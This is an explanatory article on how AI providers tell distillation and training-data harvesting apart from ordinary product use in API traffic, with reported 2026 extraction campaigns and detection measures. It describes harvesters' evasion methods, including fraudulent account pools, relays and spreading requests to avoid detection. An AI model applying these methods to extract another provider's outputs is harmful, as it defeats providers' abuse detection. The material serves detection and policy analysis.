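# Telling training-data generation from product use in AI API traffic by account behaviour

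## Why a single request does not reveal its purpose

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Most business customers build that access into their own software, such as a help desk that drafts replies or a program that reads invoices. They send requests because a product or its users need the answers now, and these requests are a production workload. Other customers send requests to store the answers and train a model on them, which is training-data generation. Providers permit some training-data generation but forbid much of it, especially for training rival models. Customers who do it without permission are harvesting.

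To enforce the rule, a provider has to tell harvesting from production work from the traffic it receives. This is hard because exactly the same request can be sent for either purpose. Providers therefore also look at how an account behaves over time.

### Access, accounts and logs

A customer uses a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The customer opens an account, to which the provider attributes requests, and creates one or more API keys. A key is a secret string that the customer's program attaches to each request so that the provider knows whom to charge.

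One account can cover many people and purposes. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers lets a company's affiliates work under the same organisation ID. Both that agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* hold the customer responsible for all activity under the account. A single account may therefore carry traffic from a shop's chatbot, an engineer's experiments and a nightly test run, as well as from a stranger if a key has leaked.

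For each request, the provider's servers can record the time, the account and key, the network address, the model, the prompt (the text sent in), the answer, and the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers generally charge by the token. For example, a log entry might show that a key belonging to account 118 sent 412 tokens to a model and received 655 back at 14:03 on a Tuesday.

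Providers need the counts for billing. The text is more sensitive, and how long a provider keeps it depends on the contract and the model. OpenAI reserves the right to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say it may retain and review inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models". Without the text, a provider can still count an account's requests but has little evidence of what they were about.

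Logs do not record the purpose of a request. Once the answer has left the provider's servers, the provider does not see whether the customer shows it to a user, files it, throws it away or trains a model on it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It takes three steps:

1. Collect prompts. They may come from public datasets or from real users' questions, or a model may write them.
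2. Send each prompt to the teacher and store the answer beside it.
3. Train the student on the stored pairs until it gives similar answers itself.

In the third step the student reads a stored prompt *x* and tries to predict the teacher's answer token by token. If the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the usual training procedure adjusts the student so as to lower the sum

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

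where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only about 0.1. Over many thousands of pairs the student drifts towards the teacher's way of answering, including whatever skill at reasoning or coding the answers display.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A laboratory that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas an API customer usually gets little more than the finished text. Even so, according to Anthropic, a competitor can use distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing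 them independently. Some harvesters ask the teacher for something other than answers to copy, such as tasks for the student to practise on or grades for the student's attempts.

Only the second step passes through the provider's API. The first and third steps, which would reveal the purpose, happen on the customer's own machines.

### What the terms forbid and permit

Storing answers does not in itself break any rule. Anthropic's terms assign its rights in the outputs to the customer and expressly allow customers to power their own products with the service. But Section D.4 forbids using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves.

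Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter. It bars customers from using outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes, and lists "model distillation" as an example. It also prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

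Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's, such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and search tools. It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with the permitted list, because a sentiment classifier that learns from labels produced by Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has Claude's outputs as its training targets. A careful customer would therefore ask for written permission.

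OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute or sell them to others, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services. OpenAI kept the ban and both exceptions in the version for US government customers approved on 30 April 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also bar customers from developing competing models and from attempting to extract or replicate Google's own.

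These rules depend on how the answers are used afterwards, which the log does not record. Suppose a shop sends 50,000 customer reviews to a model and asks whether each is positive or negative. If it displays the verdicts on its website, the requests are a production workload. If it trains a small in-house classifier on them, OpenAI's exception covers the case, and Anthropic's help article appears to as well. If it adds them to the training set of a general chatbot, it breaks both companies' terms. The 50,000 requests are the same in each case. The shop could also start by displaying the verdicts and decide a year later to train on the ones it had saved, which would not change the traffic already logged.

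A customer with written approval to train on outputs may produce traffic that looks just like a harvester's, so a provider also needs to know which customers it has authorised. Anthropic's contract helps a little, because it obliges customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

### The data-analyst prompt

In its February 2026 post, which accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic illustrated the problem with a prompt similar to ones it had seen in use. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst who combines statistical rigour with knowledge of the field. It asks for insights based on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning", not summaries or charts.

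Nothing in this prompt is suspicious. A company selling sales-analysis software might well put a paragraph like it in front of every question its users ask. The request for full reasoning is useful to someone collecting training data, because worked reasoning makes good training material, but equally useful to a manager who wants to check the figures. According to Anthropic, the prompt's purpose became clear because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

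Some of that description also fits innocent customers. The sales-analysis company would also send its paragraph tens of thousands of times, and its traffic would be just as narrow in subject. It would have less reason to keep rewording the paragraph, and even less to spread its requests over hundreds of accounts. The case against the senders therefore depends on the combination of these behaviours, since the number of repetitions alone would prove little. Anthropic published no figures with the example on how many ordinary customers show parts of the same pattern, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the combination separates the two groups.

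A provider cannot solve this problem by inspecting requests one at a time. Let *r* be the probability that a harvester sends a given request, divided by the probability that an ordinary customer sends it. A request with *r* = 1 carries no information about its sender, and a harvester can keep *r* close to 1 for every request by using prompts that ordinary customers send. If every ratio is exactly 1, the product over ten thousand requests is also 1, so the provider learns nothing by scoring each request separately and multiplying the ratios. It must then look for any remaining evidence in the text by comparing requests, to see how similar they are, what varies from one to the next, and which subjects the whole set covers.

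Some requests do have an *r* above 1. Anthropic reports that the laboratory DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which a product would not usually need. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, to detect attempts to elicit reasoning this way. They give a provider a starting point for investigation, though a tutoring service might make a similar request.

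Innocent traffic can also resemble harvesting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, recounts an anonymous post of 24 November 2026 on the forum Hacker News. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models. The suspected trigger was a set of automated regression tests, which the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings to check that its application still answered correctly.

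Nobody has confirmed the story. The author did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had made no public comment by 26 November. Several commenters thought a leaked key more likely. But whatever happened in this case, Cornelißen is right that regression tests, like harvesters, send many similar requests automatically and store the answers systematically.

### Embeddings, thresholds and two kinds of error

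To work with relations between requests, a provider needs a way to measure how alike two texts are. Comparing words is not enough, since two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. A common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With two, and with invented values, the idea looks like this:

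| Request | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A. Analyse these shop sales and explain each step | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B. Analyse these hospital admissions and explain each step | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C. Write a birthday poem for my aunt | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Each list has length 1 (its squares add up to 1), so multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results gives the similarity of the two texts. The similarity is 1 for texts with the same embedding and falls as their meanings differ more. It is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.28 for B and C. An account that sent all three requests would have an average similarity of 0.41, while one that sent only A and B would have 0.96.

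Suppose the provider computes this average for 20 accounts it knows are harvesters and 100 it knows run production workloads, then flags every account that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 catches 16 of the harvesters and 5 of the others. The detection rate, the share of harvesters flagged, is 80%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of production accounts flagged, is 5%. The five false alarms might include a firm that asks the same question about every invoice it receives, and the four missed harvesters might be collecting answers on many subjects at once.

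Raising the threshold to 0.9 spares most of the innocent customers but lets more harvesters through:

| Threshold | Harvesters flagged | Detection rate | Others flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 1 of 100 | 1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a score on which the two groups overlap less. Even then, if harvesters are much rarer among real customers than the one in six assumed here, a larger share of the flagged accounts will be innocent.

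Average similarity is a crude score because many honest products, like the invoice firm's, do one narrow thing repeatedly. Other candidates are how often a template recurs, what changes inside it, and how systematically an account works through a range of skills. Each measure is useful only if it differs enough to act on between someone storing the answers to train a model and someone using them in a product.

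## How data-generation jobs and products produce their requests

A data-generation job is a program that fills a dataset. It determines what to ask, sends the requests, and stops when it has enough answers. A product sends requests in response to users or outside events, such as someone typing a message or an invoice arriving. This difference in where requests come from would explain any difference between the two in a log.

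Researchers who build training datasets often publish their methods, including the exact prompts, so it is easy to follow how data-generation jobs produce their requests. The best evidence on how products produce theirs comes from traffic measurements released by cloud companies.

### From a template to a dataset

Suppose someone wants training data for the skill in Anthropic's data-analyst example. They might write a template like this, with the slots in braces:

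> You are an expert data analyst working in {industry}. Consider this situation: {situation}. Carry out {type of analysis} and explain every step of your reasoning.

The program starts with a list of 40 industries and a list of 25 types of analysis, which combine into 1,000 pairs. For each pair, it asks a model to invent five situations, which gives 5,000 finished prompts. It requests four answers to each prompt, or 20,000 in separate requests, because some answers will be wrong and several different good answers to the same question are all useful for training. It then discards broken answers and near-copies and saves the rest with their prompts.

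If the program keeps eight requests running at a time and each takes 20 seconds, it sends 0.4 requests a second and finishes in about 14 hours. By then it has sent exactly 20 requests for each of the 1,000 pairs. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical, and real recipes differ mainly in how they fill the slots.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began *Self-Instruct* with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand. Each request for new tasks showed OpenAI's GPT-3 a numbered list of eight tasks and left the ninth number open for the model to continue. The program drew six of the eight at random from the handwritten tasks and two from the model's earlier output, so each handwritten task appeared in about one in 29 of these requests. The program then used another template, with the same 31 examples every time, to ask whether a new task was a classification task, and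 further templates to ask for sample inputs and outputs. A single job can therefore send several templates, each with its own fixed text.

To keep the collection varied, the program accepted a new task only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every task already in the pool was below 0.7. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual form of the score is

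similarity = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

"Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" share six words in the same order, so they score 12/13, or 0.92, and the program would reject the second. "Write a letter about the delay" shares only four words with the first and scores 8/12, or 0.67, so the program would keep it. A job that filters its questions this way before requesting answers will send very few near-copies, whereas real users don't check whether somebody has already asked the same question.

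The job produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600. At OpenAI's price of two cents per 1,000 tokens, that paid for some 30 million tokens. When a team member checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. The team then trained GPT-3, the same model that had generated the data, on these examples.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a different student model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. The researchers took the same 175 tasks, simplified the procedure, and obtained 52,000 examples from a newer and much larger OpenAI model for less than $500. Training LLaMA on them cost under $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model's in 89, although the team warned that the test was small and not very varied. They restricted Alpaca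 to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms already prohibited developing competing models. The harvesting that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 involved about 300 times as many exchanges as Alpaca had examples.

A small set of seed examples tends to produce more tasks of the same sort. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Magicoder* by using public code as seeds. They took between one and fifteen consecutive lines from each of 80,000 files and inserted each fragment into the same prompt, which they used to ask GPT-3.5 for a programming problem and solution inspired by the fragment. After cleaning, they had about 75,000 entries. Half the fragments were in Python, and eight other languages supplied exactly 5,000 each. A company's own developers would be unlikely to produce such even shares, and their code would mostly come from a few related projects.

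Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, used no seed tasks. They asked GPT-4 to map human knowledge and had people prune the result to 126 disciplines. For each discipline, they asked GPT-4 ten times for a list of subjects, which gave 100 to 200 subjects on average. GPT-4 then wrote a syllabus for every subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and around five key concepts per session.

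To make a question, the program picked one or two sessions and up to five concepts, then requested a homework problem that used them. A session with five concepts allows 31 selections, and a pair of sessions allows several hundred, so the program could keep drawing new questions from one syllabus for a long time. It produced 10 million questions with answers, or between 400 and 800 per subject.

The published procedure finishes one subject before it starts the next, so a provider would see the account work through calculus, then the next subject on the list, and so on. Shuffling the list would hide this order, but the account would still cover the subjects evenly. The team wrote the questions with GPT-4 and sent them to GPT-3.5 in separate requests to be answered. If a job splits these steps between two companies' models, each company logs only one of them.

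### Several answers to one question

Collecting more answers to existing questions is easier than writing new ones. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) turned about 15,000 mathematics problems from two public training sets into 395,000 examples. For 155,000 of these, they left the question unchanged and had GPT-3.5 solve it repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much the answers vary). They kept only solutions that reached the known result. This left about ten solutions per question, so they must have requested at least that many.

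The other examples were rewritten problems, which either a model rephrased or the team reversed. In one original, the unknown is what James pays for five four-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound. The reversed versions give the total, $110, and the unknown is the number of packs. Variants like these differ in wording and sometimes in the unknown, but keep the same names, objects and prices. A search for identical prompts would miss them, but their embeddings would be close together.

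GPT-3.5 solved 81% of the original training problems correctly and 76% of the rephrased ones. The dataset excluded the wrong solutions, but the provider had still served them, so its log contains more responses than the dataset.

By 2025, interest had shifted to long worked reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how best to build a reasoning dataset, then produced one with 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science. In the first round alone, they compared 62 sources of questions and had DeepSeek-R1 answer 31,600 questions from each, nearly two million answers in total, repeating questions when a source ran short. Such development work could easily leave more traffic in a log than the final dataset does. In this case, the traffic may not have reached a commercial API, since anyone can download and run the teacher models.

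In their experiments, collecting many answers per question enlarged a source at least sixteenfold and considerably improved the student models. Questions from the best one or two sources produced better students than a mixture of eight or sixteen, and no method they tried for filtering out bad answers made a significant difference. A competent data-generation job may therefore use a narrower range of questions than a provider might expect, and may not check the answers.

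A data-generation job may also avoid asking any one provider the same question twice. *Context-CoT* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long supplied texts, describes a job that sent each question to six different teachers through their APIs, with at most eight requests running at once. It took one answer from each teacher, so each provider would have received every question once. By contrast, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) ran the same 5,000 problems three times on each of 11 teachers, with the same formatting instruction attached to every problem. That team ran the models itself, but the same job on a commercial API would send many exact repeats.

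### Recording agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A program called a harness runs the commands and returns their output. A data-generation job gives the agent a task and saves the entire sequence of steps, called a trajectory, as training data for a student model to imitate.

Agents send many requests. Each one usually has to include everything that has happened so far, so the prompts grow with each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 40-step task sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 prompt tokens. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports 3,700 selected trajectories on software tasks, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini as the teachers and a 40-step limit. At one request per step, those trajectories alone could account for up to 148,000 requests.

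Teams then discard the failures. In one experiment in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web research, 15,748 of 22,309 trajectories (71%) from a computer terminal passed an automatic check.

The shape of these conversations doesn't reveal their purpose, because a developer's coding assistant produces the same growing prompts. The fixed text may also match. The job in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) ran on OpenHands, an open-source harness that any developer can use. However, the teams behind such jobs tend to keep their set-up constant. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) ran four teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6, through one harness that required an analysis, a plan and commands at every turn.

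The tasks are a better clue. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* draws on more than 180,000 tasks from over 3,500 software projects, about 50 per project. Before each task, the team deleted the project's later history so that the agent could not look up the real solution. A working programmer wants the full history and spends weeks in the same few projects. A company that sells coding assistance to thousands of programmers would also send requests from many projects, but their later history would not be missing.

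### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning up

Some jobs use the teacher to score the student's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts to score higher. A grading request contains a question, an attempt, and a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), and the reply may be just a number. Jobs that copy the teacher's answers also use grading. In *Context-CoT*, for example, a model with a rubric checks whether each candidate answer is correct and whether its reasoning is faithful to the text.

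Grading requests have long prompts and short replies, roughly the reverse of requests that collect worked reasoning. Several attempts at the same question might appear close together in the log, all with the same rubric. A company that checks the quality of its own chatbot would send similar requests, perhaps every night.

The teacher can also write the tasks. A program must be able to check the result of each task, so the request would ask for a problem and its solution or a set of tests, much like the *Magicoder* prompt. Few finished products have customers who want thousands of unrelated exercises, but a publisher of school materials or a site that trains programmers might.

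A cleaning request gives the model raw text to tidy. A job might remove names from saved conversations, repair broken formatting or cut out failed steps. Li and colleagues followed each request for a list of subjects with another that converted the list into a format their program could read, because asking for both at once made the lists worse. Call centres and law firms also use models to tidy transcripts, so cleaning requests are probably the least useful kind in the process for distinguishing data generation from product use.

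### What measured traffic looks like

In the data-analyst example, the honest sales-analysis company's software sends the expert-analyst paragraph as a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before whatever the user has typed. The shop's figures and the manager's question follow. If the manager asks a follow-up, the software usually sends the earlier exchange with it. The paragraph stays the same until an engineer edits it. The company doesn't choose the questions, so dozens of managers may ask on a Monday morning why weekend sales fell.

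*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service over four months. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, especially for a code-completion model.

Over 48 hours on one small model, 29 of 2,412 clients (end users or applications) sent 90% of the requests. On average, each of those 29 sent about 740 times as many requests as each of the others. A model that reasons at length had more clients, but 10 of its 25,913 still sent half the requests. High volume is therefore a poor sign of harvesting, since every provider has some customers like these.

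Regular behaviour is not unusual either. Apart from their changing request rates, the largest clients behaved much the same from hour to hour, and some had steady prompt and answer lengths. One of the largest clients of an image model spent 24 hours sending images of a single size in requests of the same structure. A shop processing its product photographs could produce that pattern, as could someone labelling a training set.

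Xiang and colleagues also looked at burstiness, using the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

When requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between them is about 1, and bursts raise it. The CV for a role-playing model, which people mostly use by chatting, stayed near or below 1 all day. General-purpose models had bursts, which the researchers attributed to customers submitting batches of requests through the API. A lot of the traffic on a commercial service is therefore already automated.

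In 12 hours of traffic to a reasoning model, only about 10% of nearly two million requests could be linked into conversations of more than one turn. These conversations averaged 3.5 turns, and the next message typically came around 100 seconds after the previous one. The true share is somewhat higher, because the method misses conversations that cross the start or end of the period. Still, an account that sends only single questions is quite ordinary.

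Not all API traffic follows a daily cycle either. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.48 billion requests on a marketplace that sells access to dozens of models worldwide, and found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume. Because the users are spread across time zones, the total could be flat even if every customer kept office hours, so this finding is weak evidence about individual accounts. It does suggest that a product with users all over the world may show no more of a daily cycle than a script does.

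Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by subject and found that prompts on law, science, finance and health clustered at certain exact lengths. Templates with short slots would produce such clusters, and so would many people sending the same question. The released data contain times, models and token counts but no text, so outsiders cannot tell which caused them. Most answers were under 300 tokens, whereas the *Context-CoT* job allowed its teachers up to 24,384 tokens per answer. But length depends heavily on the model. On Alibaba's service, reasoning could be four times as long as the answer that followed it, whatever the customer wanted it for.

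Repetition across accounts also has innocent causes. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline.

The timing of requests may also differ. Most scripts send a request, wait for the whole answer, and only then send the next, which *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) calls a closed loop. Each request therefore starts just after an answer ends. Users of a product act independently, so the timing of one user's request doesn't depend on when another user's answer ends. This difference helps distinguish scripts from groups of users, but it doesn't identify which scripts are collecting training data, because a company working through its own queue of documents also runs a closed loop.

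All these measurements cover paying traffic regardless of its purpose, and some of those 29 heavy clients may well have been generating training data. The figures are therefore a fair guide to what a provider will see in its logs, but a less reliable guide to how pure production workloads behave.

### Expected differences in a log

The table compares the two processes. Its entries are expectations based on how the requests arise, and later sections cover how well measurements support them. The last column lists cases where each expectation should fail.

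| Feature of the log | Data-generation job | Production workload | Likely exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | One or several templates, perhaps with many rewordings | A system prompt that changes only when engineers edit it | Agents on the same public harness share their fixed text |
| Slot contents | Items from a list, a public dataset or another model, with few near-copies | Whatever users type or the business receives, including popular questions | Products that process catalogues or files |
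| Range of subjects | Even coverage of a planned list | A few common subjects and many rare ones | Jobs aimed at one narrow skill; test suites that cover every feature |
| Exact repeats | The same prompt several times in quick succession | The same question from different users at scattered times | Jobs that take one answer per teacher; automatic retries and regression tests |
| Conversations | Mostly single questions, or long agent tasks without human pauses | Some follow-ups, with time to read in between | Coding agents; products that only classify or extract |
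| Timing | A steady queue that ends when the dataset is full | Rises and falls with users' days and continues for months | Overnight batches; worldwide products; jobs that imitate office hours |
| Length of answers | Long reasoning, or very short grades | Depends on the product, often short | Products built on reasoning models |

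## What providers and government agencies reported in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government all published accusations of harvesting. These accusations are the main public evidence of what harvesting looks like to providers. They consist mostly of totals and descriptions, so outsiders cannot check them against the actual requests.

### The first accusations

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggested that distillation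 had continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it. API requests normally come from code, so the accusation depends on who wrote the code and why.

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning ability of its Gemini models. It took the wide variety of tasks in the prompts as a sign of an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time.

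The three campaigns in Anthropic's February post used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe versions of political questions |

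The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each over the whole length of the campaigns, which Anthropic did not give. The number varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which spreads requests across accounts to improve throughput and reliability. It may also have helped the accounts avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single effort.

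Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Someone collecting answers for training has good reason to switch at once, because a better model produces better training data and no product breaks if the style of the answers changes. A company with a finished product would usually test the new model first. Plenty of developers also try a new model on the day it comes out, however, so a fast switch would be stronger evidence of training-data generation if hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts made it together.

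Anthropic and Google relied on almost opposite clues. Anthropic listed the hallmarks of harvesting as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content of the kind most valuable for training a model. Google became suspicious because the questions were so broad. Both could be right, since a laboratory may want one skill or a general ability in several languages. A detector designed to flag only narrow traffic would probably have missed the campaign against Gemini.

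### Anthropic's September report

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack", as *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) noted at the time. In a September threat report, Anthropic described further activity by seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had ever measured, with more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, or about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day.

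Alibaba's software added the same fixed passage to every request, much as an honest product does with its system prompt.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account's record could mix the work of several organisations. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. Those requests were not necessarily training-data generation, even though they came from a company that was harvesting training data.

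Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used Claude for many of the tasks in building a training set. Claude judged other models' outputs, filtered data, cleaned reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, and wrote tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in Zhipu's system for extracting and cleaning reasoning. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, most of them for cleaning. Cleaning requests can look much like requests from a call centre, so a provider that searched only for requests for worked reasoning might have missed most of this traffic.

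In another campaign, Zhipu collected answers to computer-security challenges from a different US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so each provider logged only part of the job.

Other cases are harder to classify as either harvesting or product use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed Claude's answers back. A service that forwards other people's requests through its own accounts is called a relay. In one ten-day period, Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests were product use, because a user was waiting for each answer, but they also supplied training data. Real users determined the subjects, wording and timing, so the traffic needn't have shown any of the expected signs of a data-generation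 job.

DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain coding programs. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, or about 864,000 a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed the total reported in the February post in just over four hours.

Xiaomi saved conversations between users and its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude. It kept Claude's answers as training data and, as far as Anthropic could tell, never showed them to the users. Anthropic counted over 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days. Most of the activity began just as a free trial of a MiMo model was ending. Here too the text came from real users, but nobody was waiting for a reply, so the requests might have been timed differently from a live product's even if they were worded the same way.

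SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax set up a relay under a shell company. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic inferred that it was meant to collect the exchanges. In both cases, the people who wrote the requests wanted the answers, and an intermediary kept a copy. The requests would not show what the intermediary did with that copy.

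### Requests per account per day

The September figures allow a rough estimate of how busy each account was. If *E* is the number of exchanges, *A* the number of accounts and *D* the number of days, then

average rate = *E* / (*A* × *D*).

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | About 280 |
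| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Zhipu's figure is the least certain, because the 273 accounts and the 770,609 exchanges may not cover exactly the same period. If those accounts carried all 3 million of Zhipu's exchanges, the rate would be about 1,100 per account per day. Zhipu also rotated through its accounts. If only 30 had been active on any one day, each would have averaged about 2,600 exchanges that day, even at the lower total of 770,609.

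None of the rates in the table is unusual for a business customer. A coding agent that takes 40 steps sends about 40 requests, so 860 requests is about 21 tasks, which a small team of programmers could easily assign in a day. Xiaomi's 13 requests are fewer than one such task needs. One person might ask a chatbot six questions in a morning. By contrast, the hypothetical data-analyst job described earlier would send 20,000 requests in 14 hours if it ran on a single account.

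A limit on volume would therefore produce both false negatives and false positives. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would miss the average account in all four campaigns but flag a help desk that makes two requests for each of 600 customers. A limit of five a day would catch the average account in every campaign, but also flag a great many ordinary products. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that volume alone cannot establish malicious activity, because large companies' workloads can produce some of the same signals.

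A per-account limit forces a harvester to find more accounts. Sending 3 million requests a day takes 3,000 accounts at 1,000 requests each, or 30,000 at 100 each. Getting more accounts takes money and effort, but large numbers are available. Anthropic described one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests.

If the provider could work out which accounts belonged together, their combined volume would be much more conspicuous, but it would not reveal the purpose. The same Anthropic report describes a group of fraudulent dating apps whose operator had Claude play the people that users thought they were meeting. The operator used throwaway accounts to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 169,000 a day. That is more than twice the 77,000 a day in Zhipu's extraction system. The traffic was still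 product use, because Claude's replies went into live conversations.

### The joint advisory and its warning signs

In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to evade detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

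On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory (AA26-251A) on distillation by Chinese companies. The NSA is the main US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend American networks. The three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They advised AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, alter their answers to suspected harvesters, and share information with other providers.

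The agencies named three kinds of usage to monitor, one of which is the ratio between a subscription and its use. They say the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Unlike most API customers, subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a provider could calculate the ratio by dividing the value of the tokens used, at API prices, by the fee. A $200 subscription used for $6,000 worth of tokens would have a ratio of 30. The ratio is not informative for API accounts that pay for every token.

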